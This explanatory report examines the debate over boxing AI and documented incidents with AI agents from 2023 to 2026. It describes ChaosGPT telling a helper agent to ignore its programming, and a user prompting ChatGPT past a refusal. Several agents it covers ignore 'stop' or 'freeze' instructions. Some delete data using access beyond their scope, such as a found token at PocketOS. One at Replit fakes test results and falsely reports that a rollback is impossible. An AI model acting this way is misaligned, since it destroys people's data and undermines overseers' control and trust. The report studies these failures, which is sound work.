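# What the harms caused by freely available AI agents, 2023 to 2026, show about the case for boxing AI

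## What was the argument about boxing AI, and what did each side expect?

Boxing an AI means letting it act on the world only through a few narrow, watched channels. A boxed system might run on a computer with no network connection and exchange typed messages with one or two trusted people. Writers on AI risk have argued about the idea since the early 2000s, long before any system seemed to need it. The argument became practical in 2023, when free software began letting anyone connect a language model (the kind of AI behind ChatGPT) to the internet, a command line and personal accounts. The result so far has been many small accidents, some security breaches and no catastrophe. Some people conclude that boxing was never necessary, and others that the first systems were too weak to do much damage.

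Catastrophe here means harm on the scale of many deaths, billions of dollars or lasting loss of control over an AI system. An incident is a reported event in which an AI agent did harm, nearly did harm or acted against its user's wishes. Most incidents on record fall far short of catastrophe.

### How a language model comes to act

A language model takes in text and produces text. When OpenAI first connected its chatbot, ChatGPT, to outside services, it wrote that "the only thing language models can do out-of-the-box is emit text" (quoted in CMSWire, 2023). If that text contains an instruction, another program has to carry it out. This program, called the scaffold, gives the model tools, memory and accounts. An agent is a language model running in a loop with a scaffold. The model chooses an action, the scaffold carries it out, and the result goes back to the model, which chooses again.

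In an early, simple example of the loop, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021), in *WebGPT*, trained a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 to answer questions using a web browser. One question was why people decided that certain words were "bad". The scaffold first writes the model a short summary containing the question, the visible part of the current web page and a few other details. The model has to answer with one command from a fixed list, so it might issue a search for the history of swearing. The scaffold sends that query to Bing and writes a new summary that includes the results. The model picks a link and the scaffold fetches the page. The model scrolls down, finds a helpful passage and issues the command to quote it, and the scaffold stores the passage with the page's title and domain name. The scaffold ignores any output that is not a listed command, but still counts it towards the maximum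 number of actions, which was 100 in the team's evaluations. The model's only memory of earlier steps is what the summary records. When the model issues a command to stop or reaches a limit, it composes its answer from the stored quotations.

The same loop works with tools other than a browser. If the scaffold has a command line, the loop can install a program or delete a folder, and if it has an email account, the loop can write to strangers. The damage a bad choice can do depends largely on which commands the scaffold will carry out.

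Who controls the scaffold also matters. Anyone can download an open scaffold, such as Auto-GPT or, later, OpenClaw, change it and run it with whatever permissions they like. A company-run agent, such as Claude Code, Cursor or Replit's agent, is an AI or software company's product with its own default limits. A company's good safety record may be largely due to defaults that the user of an open scaffold can quickly remove. Companies and governments also run agents in their own tests, sometimes with safeguards switched off to see what happens, so a frightening test result may come from a situation no customer has faced. In each case, the underlying model is the language model that the scaffold calls, either through a company's paid interface or from weights (the file of learned numbers that makes up a model) on the user's own machine.

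### The case against the box

The original proposal was to seal a powerful AI in hardware with a single channel to its programmers, and to let it out only once they were convinced it was safe. Yudkowsky, an early and influential writer on AI risk, presented this proposal in a 2002 dialogue. He argued that securing the hardware matters little, because a mind that thinks faster and better than a human would make the person at the terminal want to open the box. He also conceded that the box "might work" against an AI less capable than a human, which matters a good deal for the period since 2023.

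People replied that they could always just say no, so Yudkowsky offered to test this in a role-play. In March 2002 he played the AI in a private chat with Nathan Russell as gatekeeper, and in July he played against David McFadzean. Yudkowsky would owe the gatekeeper $10 in the first game and $20 in the second if the gatekeeper didn't let the AI out. Yudkowsky won both games. Their only rules were secrecy and a minimum of two hours. He wrote a fuller protocol afterwards, and says he had already followed its rules for the AI player. The AI player may not offer real money or make real threats, and wins only if the gatekeeper knowingly decides to release the AI, not if the gatekeeper is tricked into it. The gatekeeper may resist by any means, even by dropping out of character, but has to keep talking.

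The two chats are hard to interpret because nobody else has read them. *Shut up and do the impossible*, Yudkowsky's later essay on the games, quotes a baffled onlooker who said he could type "No" every few minutes for two hours while reading other web pages. The wiki article *AI-box experiment* says Yudkowsky also lost some later games, which his official page leaves out. It also makes the best case for taking the wins seriously, which is that two hours is a short time to win over a determined opponent, while a real AI would have far longer and would need to succeed only once. Yudkowsky called the results "strictly anecdotal evidence", which seems right. They show that a human talked at least two people out of a position they had agreed to hold, but they give no success rate, and they concern an AI much smarter than the guard.

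Ten years later, *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) examined the "Oracle AI", a system that acts in the world only by answering questions. The paper reviewed ways its owners might control it and found that even so narrow a design presented considerable challenges. A later critic complained that this and similar papers discussed only whether containment was feasible, and so left readers with the impression that successful containment would be enough for a safe outcome.

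A different objection grants that the box might hold. In *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) describe it as the answer they used to give in the old debate. An AI whose computers were buried in a dozen metres of concrete, with nobody allowed near them, would do no harm. It would also cure no diseases and invent nothing, and people build such systems because they want inventions. Suppose, then, that the AI may talk to one person, Alice, in the hope that this will lead to new technology. If the technology is beyond what humans could devise alone, Alice will have to do many things she does not fully understand, and the AI can in effect act in the world through her. Even if she is not gullible, the AI gains influence through the same channel that makes it useful.

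This argument is strong when applied to superintelligence, because it assumes that nobody can check what comes out of the box. It is much weaker for less capable systems. WebGPT could read much of the web but could not fill in a form, and its answers came with quotations that readers could look up. According to Nakano and colleagues, people preferred those answers to the top-voted ones on Reddit 69% of the time. WebGPT was useful inside a fairly tight box, and there are many possible settings between that box and the slab of concrete.

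### How the box fell out of use

The old assumption also began to fail publicly with WebGPT, which had live access to the web during its training as well as afterwards. Nakano and colleagues warned that a model with access to forms could edit Wikipedia to construct a reliable-looking reference for its own answer, and that if it happened to do this in training, reinforcement learning (training by reward) would probably strengthen the behaviour. They judged the risk from WebGPT itself to be very low, because it could only send queries to Bing and follow links that already existed, and its abilities seemed far below what it would need to get round those limits. But they argued that the burden of proof for giving models web access should rise as the models become more capable, and they suggested tripwire tests to catch exploitative behaviour early.

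The limits were somewhat looser than they sound. In his 2002 rules, Yudkowsky wrote that a real AI could obviously escape through an internet connection that can send arbitrary GET requests, the kind a browser uses to fetch a page. WebGPT had less access than that because it could not make up its own addresses. But as one commenter in the ensuing debate observed, fetching a page is harmless only in theory, since badly built sites log people out or delete files when a program follows a link.

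That debate took place mostly in online forums. WebGPT's sharpest critic objected to training language models by reward on the open internet, where many side effects are permanent. He thought this was about the worst path the field could take, and he expected others to follow OpenAI with stronger models. Nobody in the main exchange claimed that WebGPT itself was dangerous, and the critic said outright that connecting GPT-3 to the internet was not risky at its level of ability. One of the WebGPT researchers had already answered a version of this concern. He argued that more capable models need less access to do harm, so only severe restrictions would add much safety, and those would greatly hinder research. He thought it was better to let problems surface while the stakes were low, though he wanted people to think carefully before training models on tasks that require real-world side effects.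 The critic found it odd that the researcher favored hardly any restrictions, because his argument seemed to support severe ones.

Another participant, who had discussed the risks with the WebGPT team early on, thought boxing was close to worthless as a general norm. He argued that an AI smart enough to cause serious trouble with web access could very likely cause it without web access, so routine boxing mostly raises the level of ability a system must reach before people recognise it as dangerous. He would rather have a less capable model with more freedom than a more capable one that was boxed.

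Much of the disagreement depended on the gap between two levels of ability, which nobody had measured. At the lower level, an AI with free access to the world can do serious damage. At the higher level, it can do so even from inside a box. If the gap is small, boxing delays the danger by a few months and makes the AI much less useful. If the gap is large, boxing prevents real harm for a long time, and being in the habit of working without it is harmful. The WebGPT researcher acknowledged that the gap might be large but said he did not find this persuasive. His critic replied that it was the main scenario for most alignment research (the attempt to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend), since many plans involved getting useful work out of AIs that could not yet break out.

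Facebook's AI researchers had published a language model with access to a search engine about six months before OpenAI did. Their model received only the documents that the search returned, and could not follow links to other pages.

The argument then moved from research to products. On 23 March 2023, OpenAI's *ChatGPT plugins* (2023) announced tools that let the chatbot look up current information, run computations and use other companies' services. OpenAI said it was releasing them gradually to study real-world use and safety problems, which applied the argument for learning early to a consumer product. TechCrunch reported that OpenAI admitted a ChatGPT with web access might send fraudulent and spam emails or bypass safety restrictions. The company said it had built in safeguards informed by red teams, people who attack a system to find its faults. It also kept some boxing in the product,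 since ChatGPT ran computer code in a sandbox, a walled-off environment that limits what a program can touch.

A month later, in *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI*, the physicist Max Tegmark (2023) listed four things that he said conventional wisdom had warned against doing with powerful AI. The first was teaching it to code, because that helps it to improve itself. The second was connecting it to the internet, where it could learn to manipulate people and gain power. The third was giving it a public API (an interface through which other people's software can call the model), because malicious users would build on it. The fourth was starting an arms race, because everyone would then put speed before safety. Industry, he wrote, had done all four. The second and third concern boxing, and a scaffold like Auto-GPT depended on companies offering a public API.

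By 2025 even the opponents of boxing treated the subject as history. Yudkowsky and Soares write that the idea that AI companies might try to keep advanced AI in a box now seems "rather quaint", and recall that sceptics of AI risk used to insist nobody would be foolish enough to let it out. They attribute the change mostly to commercial pressure. An AI that can read a customer's email and search the web earns more money than one that cannot, and a company that held back would lose ground to a more reckless one. Smaller developers connect each new model to every tool they can find as soon as they can.

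### Did the safety advocates talk the box to death?

Some people sympathetic to the worries about AI blame the field itself for the lack of boxing. In their account, optimists proposed boxing, Yudkowsky and others refuted the idea, AI companies concluded that boxing was pointless, and safety advocates were then astonished to see language models connected to the internet. Hardly anyone had campaigned for keeping AI offline, they say, even though Tegmark called it conventional wisdom. One commenter wondered whether a strong push for boxing might have delayed ChatGPT's plugins by a year or two. Another had proposed developing advanced AI in a sandbox, on data stripped of information about humans and computers. Worried colleagues told him the scheme would fail against extremely superhuman systems. Some months later, he said, the same sort of people had begun to find it reasonable compared with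 what the industry was doing.

One participant disputed that history, saying that people in the field broadly agreed that boxing could not hold a steadily improving AI for long, but had never agreed that it was useless in the meantime, when a good box might gain people months or even years. A campaign may not have achieved much anyway. The commercial pressure that Yudkowsky and Soares describe existed regardless of what people wrote on forums, and even a commenter who called the neglect of boxing the safety community's largest failure conceded that OpenAI and its rivals would probably have resisted.

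The stronger part of the complaint is that an imperfect box can still be useful. A weak chess player described losing repeatedly to the program Stockfish even when it played without its queen, but usually beating it when it played without its rooks as well. Handicaps add up, so a box need not hold forever to be worth having. If escape is difficult, the first attempts will probably be clumsy ones by systems not quite capable of it, and people will notice them. He compared this to having a fire alarm. The argument from superintelligence does not affect this point, which concerns the systems that come before superintelligence. The point does assume that there will be clumsy attempts and that somebody will be watching for them. A very fast jump in ability, of the kind that Yudkowsky expected, would leave little time for such attempts or for anyone to notice them.

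### Two claims, and three readings of the record

People who look back on this debate often confuse the claim that developers would box their systems with the claim that unboxed systems would do great harm. The first claim was wrong. Companies sell AI without the strict box of the early debates, and open scaffolds let users remove most of the partial limits that remain. This doesn't show whether the second claim, which this report examines, is true, because developers may have left their systems unboxed out of carelessness or because there was little danger.

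Yudkowsky's 2002 argument was about minds far beyond human level, and he allowed that a box might be enough for anything less. The WebGPT team and their chief critic agreed that GPT-3 with a browser posed little danger. So the best-known opponents of unboxed AI had not forecast that the agents of 2023 would bring disaster, and the absence of one does not refute them. Others did make bolder forecasts. One participant in the forum debates warned that AIs with unrestricted web access would not need to be general to wreak havoc, and that the result might be something like a smart computer virus. The record since 2023 is a much more direct test of that kind of prediction.

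There are three possible explanations for the absence of a catastrophe. The optimists' explanation is that such agents are not dangerous enough to need boxing. If that is right, incidents should become more common as more people use agents, but the worst ones should stay about as bad as the models improve. The worst ones might even become milder, since a better model misreads its instructions less often.

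Pessimists think no catastrophe happened because the agents were not yet able to cause one. If so, the worst incidents should grow more serious with each generation of models, and should shift from blunders towards competent actions that the user did not want. Tests inside companies should show dangerous abilities before the public encounters them. But this view predicts no catastrophe for as long as the agents stay below some threshold of ability, and nobody can say in advance where that threshold lies. A pessimist who names no level of ability at which trouble should have started can explain any length of time without a catastrophe.

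The third possibility is that other limits kept harm low. A person who runs an open scaffold has usually escaped fewer restrictions than it seems. The underlying model may refuse a harmful request because its makers trained it to. If the scaffold calls the model through a paid interface, the provider can monitor the traffic and ban the account. Deleted files may exist in a backup, and somebody may notice what is happening and stop the agent. These are the remaining restraints, the limits that still apply when the scaffold is open. If they kept harm low, then harm should depend on which of them are missing as well as on how able the model is. The worst cases should mostly involve agents that run unwatched, on machines without backups, using downloaded models whose refusals have been trained out. The danger should also rise as better models become available to download, even if no company loosens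 its own rules.

This third reading overlaps with the case for boxing, because a provider that monitors traffic and can cut it off is watching a channel, which is a large part of what boxing originally meant. If restraints like that prevented a catastrophe, the record supports a loose, partial kind of boxing, though not the sealed room of 2002.

All three readings could be partly true. While agents are weak, all three predict nearly the same pattern of many small incidents and no large ones, so counting incidents will not distinguish between them. It would be better to compare a stronger model with a weaker one under the same restraints, or the same model with and without a particular restraint.

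## What could the free agents of 2023 and 2024 do, and what harm did they cause?

The first popular open scaffolds appeared within a week of OpenAI announcing plugins for ChatGPT. Yohei Nakajima, a venture capitalist in Seattle, published the design that became BabyAGI on 28 March 2023. Two days later Toran Bruce Richards, a game developer in Edinburgh, uploaded Auto-GPT to GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Open Interpreter, which lets a language model run commands on the user's own computer, followed later that year. The known harm from all three in 2023 and 2024 was little more than bills, wasted time and some unpleasant tweets. Users of free software have no duty to report losses, so small ones, such as a deleted folder, probably went unrecorded, but a large one would have been hard to miss.

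### What the programs could do

Nakajima had noticed people using ChatGPT as a start-up "co-founder" and wondered whether GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, could run the whole company. That idea led to BabyAGI, according to *BabyAGI is taking Silicon Valley by storm. Should we be scared?* (Kahn, 2023). Nakajima built a loop around a to-do list. The program takes the first task, sends it to the model with the overall objective, and stores the answer in a database. It then has the model suggest new tasks based on that answer and sort the list by priority, and starts again at the top. According to BabyAGI's README (the file that introduces the code), all this took 140 lines, 35 of them comments or blanks. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI with the full range of human abilities, and Nakajima added that he did not mean to imply he had made one.

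His original version could write text but could not act. If the task was to email a customer, the model wrote text about emailing a customer and the loop moved on to the next task. *BabyAGI*, a guide from LangChain, which makes a toolkit for such programs, notes that without tools the program produces a list of tasks but no concrete results. Other developers soon added tools.

From the start, Auto-GPT could search the web, visit sites, save files and start further copies of the model to help. By default it stopped before each action until the user typed "y", though the user could also approve the next several actions at once. A setting called continuous mode removed the approval step. Auto-GPT's developers advised against using it because the program might "run forever or carry out actions you would not usually authorize". They disclaimed responsibility for data loss and system failure. For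 tasks that needed high security, they recommended a virtual machine, a simulated computer that keeps a program away from the real one. Auto-GPT therefore came with a partial box, but users decided whether to use it and whether to keep the approval step.

Open Interpreter's makers treated the lack of a box as a selling point. OpenAI already offered a Code Interpreter inside ChatGPT, which ran on OpenAI's computers without internet access, stopped after 120 seconds and accepted at most 100 MB of files. Open Interpreter's README lists these restrictions and says that Open Interpreter has full internet access, can use any software package, and has no limits on time or file size. The user had to approve code before it ran, but the safety page explains how to turn off the approval step and describes sandbox support as experimental.

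Open Interpreter also gained more permissions. Its first releases of 2024 added control of the screen, mouse and keyboard, and then of the mail, text messages, contacts and calendar on a Mac, according to the project's *Releases*. In November 2024, the programmer Simon Willison asked it to find the largest files on his desktop. It wrote some Python, ran it after he approved, and returned a list that looked correct. Willison (2024) wrote in *open-interpreter* that there were "all sorts of ways things could go wrong" if users did not read the code before approving it, and that he would trust a sandbox more than the project's plan to scan the code for danger.

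Many people at least looked at this software. Auto-GPT had 161,310 stars and 42,098 forks on GitHub by late April 2024, according to Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects. BabyAGI has about 22,000 stars, according to SourcePulse's *babyagi* page. A star is a bookmark and a fork is a copy that its owner can change, so these numbers don't show how many people ran the programs. Running Auto-GPT also required a paid OpenAI account. People who ran it were not always cautious. One visitor to its chat server in April 2023 reported that people were streaming their trials around the clock, and that the most common test task was "make paperclips", a joke about the thought experiment in which an AI with that goal destroys the world.

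### ChaosGPT

In early April 2023, one user set up a modified Auto-GPT under the name ChaosGPT, described it as a "destructive, power-hungry, manipulative AI", and gave it five goals. IFLScience listed them as destroying humanity, establishing global dominance, causing chaos and destruction, controlling humanity through manipulation, and attaining immortality. The user added a line of explanation to each goal. Under manipulation, the user wrote that the AI planned to control human emotions through social media.

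ChaosGPT's owner chose continuous mode, so no human approved its steps. The Decoder's *ChaosGPT is the first public attempt to destroy humanity with AI* reports that the scaffold called GPT-3.5, the weaker predecessor of GPT-4, through OpenAI's paid interface. The agent could browse the web, read and write files, communicate with other GPT agents and execute code.

A video of about 25 minutes shows what followed. The model first wrote that it needed to find the most destructive weapons available to humans. Its plan, which Futurism reproduced, had three steps: search Google for "most destructive weapons", write an article on the results, and design strategies for using the weapons in its long-term planning. The search led to a news article about the Tsar Bomba, the nuclear bomb the Soviet Union tested in 1961. The model then proposed to tweet about the bomb to attract followers interested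 in destructive weapons.

ChaosGPT then started a helper agent, also running on GPT-3.5, to research weapons further. The helper replied that it was focused only on peace. ChaosGPT planned to deceive the helper and told it to ignore its programming. When this did not work, it went back to Google. The Decoder adds that ChaosGPT concluded it needed more power before it could have such a bomb, and that the way to get power was to manipulate people within the law.

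Vice's *Someone Asked an Autonomous AI to ‘Destroy Humanity’* reported that the results at that point consisted of two tweets, posted to an account with 19 followers. One called human beings "among the most destructive and selfish creatures in existence". The account later passed 7,000 followers, presumably because of the press coverage, and kept announcing that humanity was doomed.

The intentions behind this run are clear, so it is the nearest thing to a direct test of an agent told to do its worst. The agent had a malicious goal, internet access and the ability to run code, with nobody approving its actions, and it achieved nothing. But this was one short filmed run with a model that was already second-best, and the owner may mainly have wanted an audience. The agent's turn to Twitter follows fairly directly from the owner's own line about social media, even though it looks like a strategy.

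The helper's refusal is an early case of a model's training restraining it when the scaffold did not. Training worked inconsistently, since a model of the same family had readily accepted the villain's role. The refusal also made little difference, because a willing helper would have produced more notes on famous bombs, and the agent had no plan for turning notes into a weapon.

### Why long plans collapsed

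People with ordinary goals did not get much further. In *On AutoGPT*, Mowshowitz (2023), who writes a newsletter on AI, summed up what the program had accomplished as "So far? Nothing, absolutely nothing". He added that some users found it faster for market research than GPT-4 or Bing alone, but the other reports he found described an agent that got distracted, went in loops and left things half finished.

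These faults all come from the way the loop works. As with WebGPT, the model's only memory was what the scaffold gave it, and the models of 2023 could take in only several thousand words at a time. As a job grew, the scaffold had to summarise or leave out earlier steps. If the record of a search was lost, the agent might well run the same search again and again. The scaffold could store old results in a database, but this helped only if it retrieved the right one at the right moment.

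Invented results do more lasting damage. A model that can't find a price may make up a plausible one. The scaffold stores it as a finding, and later steps build on it. A chat user can object after each answer, but in continuous mode the model works mostly from its own output.

Even without loops or inventions, small errors would make most long plans fail. If each step succeeds independently with probability *p*, and one failure ruins the task, then a task of *n* steps succeeds with probability *pⁿ*.

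| Reliability per step | Chance of completing 50 steps | Length at which the chance falls to half |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 95% | about 8% | about 13 steps |
| 99% | about 61% | about 69 steps |
| 99.9% | about 95% | about 693 steps |

Real agents can do better or worse than this model. If an agent notices and repairs half of its mistakes, its reliability per step rises from 95% to an effective 97.5%, and its chance of finishing 50 steps rises from 8% to about 28%. An agent that stores its mistakes as facts does worse than the table shows, because each stored mistake makes later steps less reliable.

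The calculation applies to harmful plans as much as useful ones. Acquiring a weapon or running a long fraud takes many dependent steps, and an agent that cannot finish a market survey will not finish those either. This is probably the main reason ChaosGPT was funny. Its failure is not very reassuring about later agents, because a seemingly small improvement in the success rate per step, from 95% to 99.9%, makes the feasible plan about fifty times longer. Someone watching only for completed schemes would therefore see almost none for a long time before seeing many.

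An agent can cause an accident without carrying out a long plan. If one step in a thousand is a destructive command, a 50-step task has roughly a 5% chance of including one, however bad the agent is at finishing it. In April 2026, an agent far more capable than Auto-GPT deleted a company's database and all its backups in nine seconds, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026).

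Unreliability is also less of a limit for someone who can keep trying. With an 8% chance per attempt, 50 independent attempts give about a 98% chance of at least one success, if failures cost little and don't alert anybody. In 2023, GPT-4's basic price was 3 cents per thousand tokens (fragments of words) of input and 6 cents per thousand of output. If a typical step used 6,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output, it cost 24 cents, so a 50-step attempt cost $12 and 50 attempts cost $600. That would deter a bored hobbyist but not a serious criminal. The criminal would have had more trouble finding a harmful task on which the agent had even an 8% chance of success.

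### What people concluded at the time

Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist and former head of the Allen Institute for AI, was also concerned about money. He told Kahn that the most immediate risk was running up a large OpenAI bill by accident. But he thought agents built on GPT could be much more powerful than language models alone, and that it was easy to imagine them becoming difficult to control.

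Mowshowitz thought Auto-GPT was harmless for the moment and was glad it existed. He would have preferred AI systems that only answered questions, but he took projects like ChaosGPT as proof that people would turn any model into an agent as soon as they could. If they waited until models were very capable, the world would suddenly face very capable agents, a danger he called an "agent overhang". He thought it was better to meet weak agents first, which would give some warnings and chances to correct mistakes. One of the WebGPT researchers had defended web access on similar grounds.

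The argument works only if people act on the warnings, and Mowshowitz himself doubted that they would. He predicted that safety testers would find things in a future GPT-5 that everyone had previously called reasons not to release a model, and that the company would then announce some safeguards and release it anyway. If he was right, meeting weak agents first might mostly get people used to agents.

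Mowshowitz took Sarah Constantin more seriously than any other sceptic. She accepted that a sufficiently powerful, goal-driven AI would threaten humanity's existence, but she did not expect one in the 2020s and thought one unlikely in the 2030s. In Mowshowitz's summary of her essay, such an AI would need a model of cause and effect, and goals that stay the same when its way of describing the world changes. She thought nobody was close to building either, and that the financial incentive to try was not especially strong. Mowshowitz was confident she was wrong about the incentive. He also expected that a few years of tinkering by people across the internet would make goals robust enough, and that models would grasp cause and effect as they got better at representing the world. Auto-GPT's failures could not show who was right, since both agreed that it lacked what a dangerous agent would need.

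In *How AGI can conquer the world and what to do about it*, the computer scientist Diomidis Spinellis (2023) assumed that AI companies would restrict their systems' access to the world, and considered how a user might undo this by building a gateway to the web. He asked ChatGPT to write one. It first answered that it could not access external networks, but after a few more prompts it wrote a short loop that fetches any web address the model supplies and feeds the result back. Auto-GPT had by then been giving models web access for two weeks. Spinellis argued that accidents and ill-intentioned people were inevitable, so society needed monitoring and defences as well as controls on the AI itself.

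Some of the forecasts have proved right. Mowshowitz expected neither a string of major incidents nor major accomplishments in the short term, and thought the first useful agents would do narrow tasks with known steps. He also predicted that by the end of 2023 somebody would have set an agent loose on the internet with no way to shut it down, but no well-documented case from that year fits. An Auto-GPT user could stop the program by pressing Ctrl+C, and OpenAI could close the account behind it.

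People could already avoid OpenAI's power to do that, because by spring 2023 BabyAGI could also run on Llama, a model whose weights they could keep on their own machines. Llama was much weaker than GPT-4, but the investor Nathan Benaich told Kahn that free models as capable as GPT-4 might one day drive such agents, as they now do.

Nakajima had archived the original BabyAGI by September 2024. Agents now complete long programming jobs that Auto-GPT could not have held in memory, mostly because the underlying models improved. Open Interpreter is now a coding agent built on a modified copy of OpenAI's Codex. Real Python's *Open Interpreter* describes built-in sandboxing on Mac, Linux and Windows, with several levels of approval. A single option, `--yolo`, still turns off both the sandboxing and the approvals.

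## What damage have agents done without an attacker?

By 2025, people were giving agents access to live company databases, full mailboxes and years of working files, so a mistake could do far more damage than running up a large OpenAI bill. Even so, the best documented accidents of 2025 and 2026 were far from catastrophic. In perhaps the worst of them, a small software company went about three days without its customers' recent bookings. Most of the agents damaged only their own users' data, and in both cases involving a company's database, the provider recovered the data. But in 2026 two agents harmed strangers in ways their users had not asked for.

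The cases below fall into three groups. A blunder is a mistake in an ordinary step of the work. An ignored instruction is a case where the agent did something the user had told it not to do. In an unrequested act against a third party, the agent succeeds at something nobody asked for and harms someone other than the user. Better models should make fewer blunders, but the same improvements could make unrequested acts more effective, so these acts matter most to the case for boxing.

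### Blunders

In September 2026, a developer was using Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, to repair software that analyses historical stock-options data. The agent could run commands and delete files on his Windows computer. According to the Ukrainian news site InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026), he told it to copy the files it needed, fix and test the copies, and leave the originals alone. The first ten of eleven repair jobs went well. The last was to rebuild a test environment, a "mirror" of his working files. The mirror contained 614 Windows junctions, which look like folders but point to other places on the disk, in this case to the live files. While clearing out the mirror, the agent treated the junctions as ordinary folders, followed them and deleted about 55,550 files. Only about 7,300 of those needed deleting, and the other 48,218 were live files.

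This took 103 seconds, according to TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*. The agent deleted over 500 files a second, so watching the screen would not have helped much. The agent itself reported the damage to the developer, Craig, in a message that began by telling him to stop and read it. It had also wrecked the project's Git repository, which stores the history programmers normally use to restore lost work. Git could still list thousands of file names but no longer had their contents. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* calls the history unrecoverable and notes that Reddit users criticised the lack of a remote backup. The loss therefore looks permanent, but the only source for the story is one developer's Reddit post, which has since disappeared.

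A month earlier, the developer Sebastien Guillemot lost 700 GB of data, including a week's work, while testing a safeguard against accidental deletion. He had asked Claude Fable, one of Anthropic's models, for a script that would give each agent its own temporary folder and clean it up afterwards. Fable suggested a check for agents that were still running, but Guillemot found the code too complicated. Fable then started a second copy of itself to look for faults in the script. Anthropic's software flagged the script as risky and switched to older models, first Opus 5 and then Opus 4.8, which ran the test that deleted his files. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* suggests that the switch may have contributed. If so, a safety measure made the accident more likely by giving a delicate job to a weaker model.

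Opus 5 mistook a developer's home directory for a temporary backup and deleted it, then responded "Sorry, typo", according to Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup*.

Human programmers make mistakes like these too, though rarely as fast. Ordinary precautions would have limited the damage. A copy on another machine would have saved Craig's files. A sandbox that let the agent write only inside the mirror would probably have blocked the deletion, because the live files were elsewhere on the disk.

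### Ignored instructions

Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, spent nine days in July 2025 building an app with Replit's agent. Replit also supplied the database and the servers. Lemkin asked for a front end to a database of business contacts, and later told the agent to "freeze" the code, according to *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, a post on a University of Alicante blog. When he came back, the agent had erased the database. Fortune (2025) reported that it held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

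The agent also produced fake test results and wrongly told Lemkin that he could not roll back the deletion, which delayed the recovery, according to the AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* page. Replit's introductory guide described a rollback feature that covered database changes, The Stack notes. Replit recovered the data, according to the Alicante post. Its chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable", offered a refund and announced that Replit would separate development databases from live ones, according to SFist (2025). The freeze seems to have been only an instruction to the model, since the agent could still write to the live database.

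Summer Yue's case, in February 2026, involved fewer built-in limits. Yue, director of alignment at Meta's Superintelligence Labs, was using OpenClaw, an open scaffold created by Peter Steinberger that can manage a person's email, calendar and messages. She ran it on a Mac mini and gave it access to her email. It had worked well for weeks on a small "toy" inbox. She then asked it to check her real inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to", according to her posts as quoted by Willison (2026). The better-known wording, "confirm before acting", is her later paraphrase.

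The real inbox was too big for the model to take in at once. OpenClaw deals with this through compaction, which replaces older parts of a conversation with a short summary, and Yue says her instruction got lost in the process. Forgetting had made Auto-GPT repeat its searches, but here it removed the only safeguard on her email. The agent began trashing everything older than 15 February that was not on its list of messages to keep. Between 6:00 and 6:03 pm, Yue asked what it was doing, then wrote "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW". It carried on until she ran to the Mac mini and killed the processes.

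Compaction explains why the agent started, but not why it continued after Yue's later messages. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*, other users told Yue that OpenClaw's built-in stop command is the word "stop" on its own. None of her messages was just that word. Her screenshots don't show whether the model had received her messages before it issued its next commands, so the agent may have disregarded them, or the scaffold may have failed to pass them on in time.

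Accounts of the loss vary. The researcher Kate Crawford said at a technology conference the next month that the agent had deleted Yue's "entire inbox" (Ahmed, 2026, *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’*). The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) says only that the agent tried to delete emails. In the exchange that Yue published, the agent wrote that it had trashed and archived hundreds of emails (The Daily Star, *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*). That account is probably closest to the truth, though TechCrunch could not verify what had happened to the inbox. Archived emails are not lost, and Gmail normally keeps trashed ones for 30 days, so Yue could probably have restored most of them.

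The PocketOS accident did much more harm. PocketOS makes software that car rental businesses use for reservations and payments. On 24 April 2026, its founder, Jer Crane, was using Cursor's agent, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, for a routine job in a staging environment, which is a separate set-up for testing. The agent ran into a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. It used an access token it had found in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web domains, without realising that Railway's tokens also allowed their holder to delete live data. Railway's interface did not require confirmation, and the volume, which contained the live database, was deleted in nine seconds.

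Crane described the results about 30 hours later in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. Railway stored a volume's backups in the volume itself, so the newest copy he could restore was three months old. On the Saturday, people arrived to collect rental cars, and the businesses had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the businesses reconstruct the bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

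The widespread claim that the agent destroyed all the backups comes from this early account. Crane posted on 27 April that Railway had recovered the data, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026), which adds that Railway keeps off-site backups for disasters. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway, confirms that PocketOS has all its data back. Apparently, the only backups the agent deleted were those PocketOS could restore itself.

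Crane says the agent violated both Cursor's rules and his project's. The rule the agent quoted afterwards forbade destructive *git* commands unless the user asked for them. Deleting a Railway volume is not a git command, so the agent violated the rule's purpose more clearly than its wording, although nobody had asked it to delete anything. The agent later said it thought the volume belonged only to the staging environment. If that is true, the case is also partly a mistake. But the agent needed some competence to search for a credential that would get it past an obstacle, and in that respect the case resembles the unrequested acts described below.

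Crane also lists earlier complaints about Cursor. In December 2025, a user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING", and the agent acknowledged the message and then ran more commands. A Cursor employee admitted to a critical bug in Plan Mode, a restriction built into the software that should have kept the agent from changing anything.

The agents' apologies in these cases are weak evidence about what went wrong. When a user asks a model why it did something, it writes a plausible answer from the text in its context, which may not describe the actual cause. When Yue asked her agent whether it remembered her instruction, it replied that it did and had violated it. If compaction had removed the instruction, the agent most likely got it from her question, which repeated it. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* similarly warns about details that came from the chatbot.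 The main events at PocketOS don't depend on the agent's confession, because Railway confirms that the agent found a token and used it to delete the volume.

### Unrequested acts against third parties

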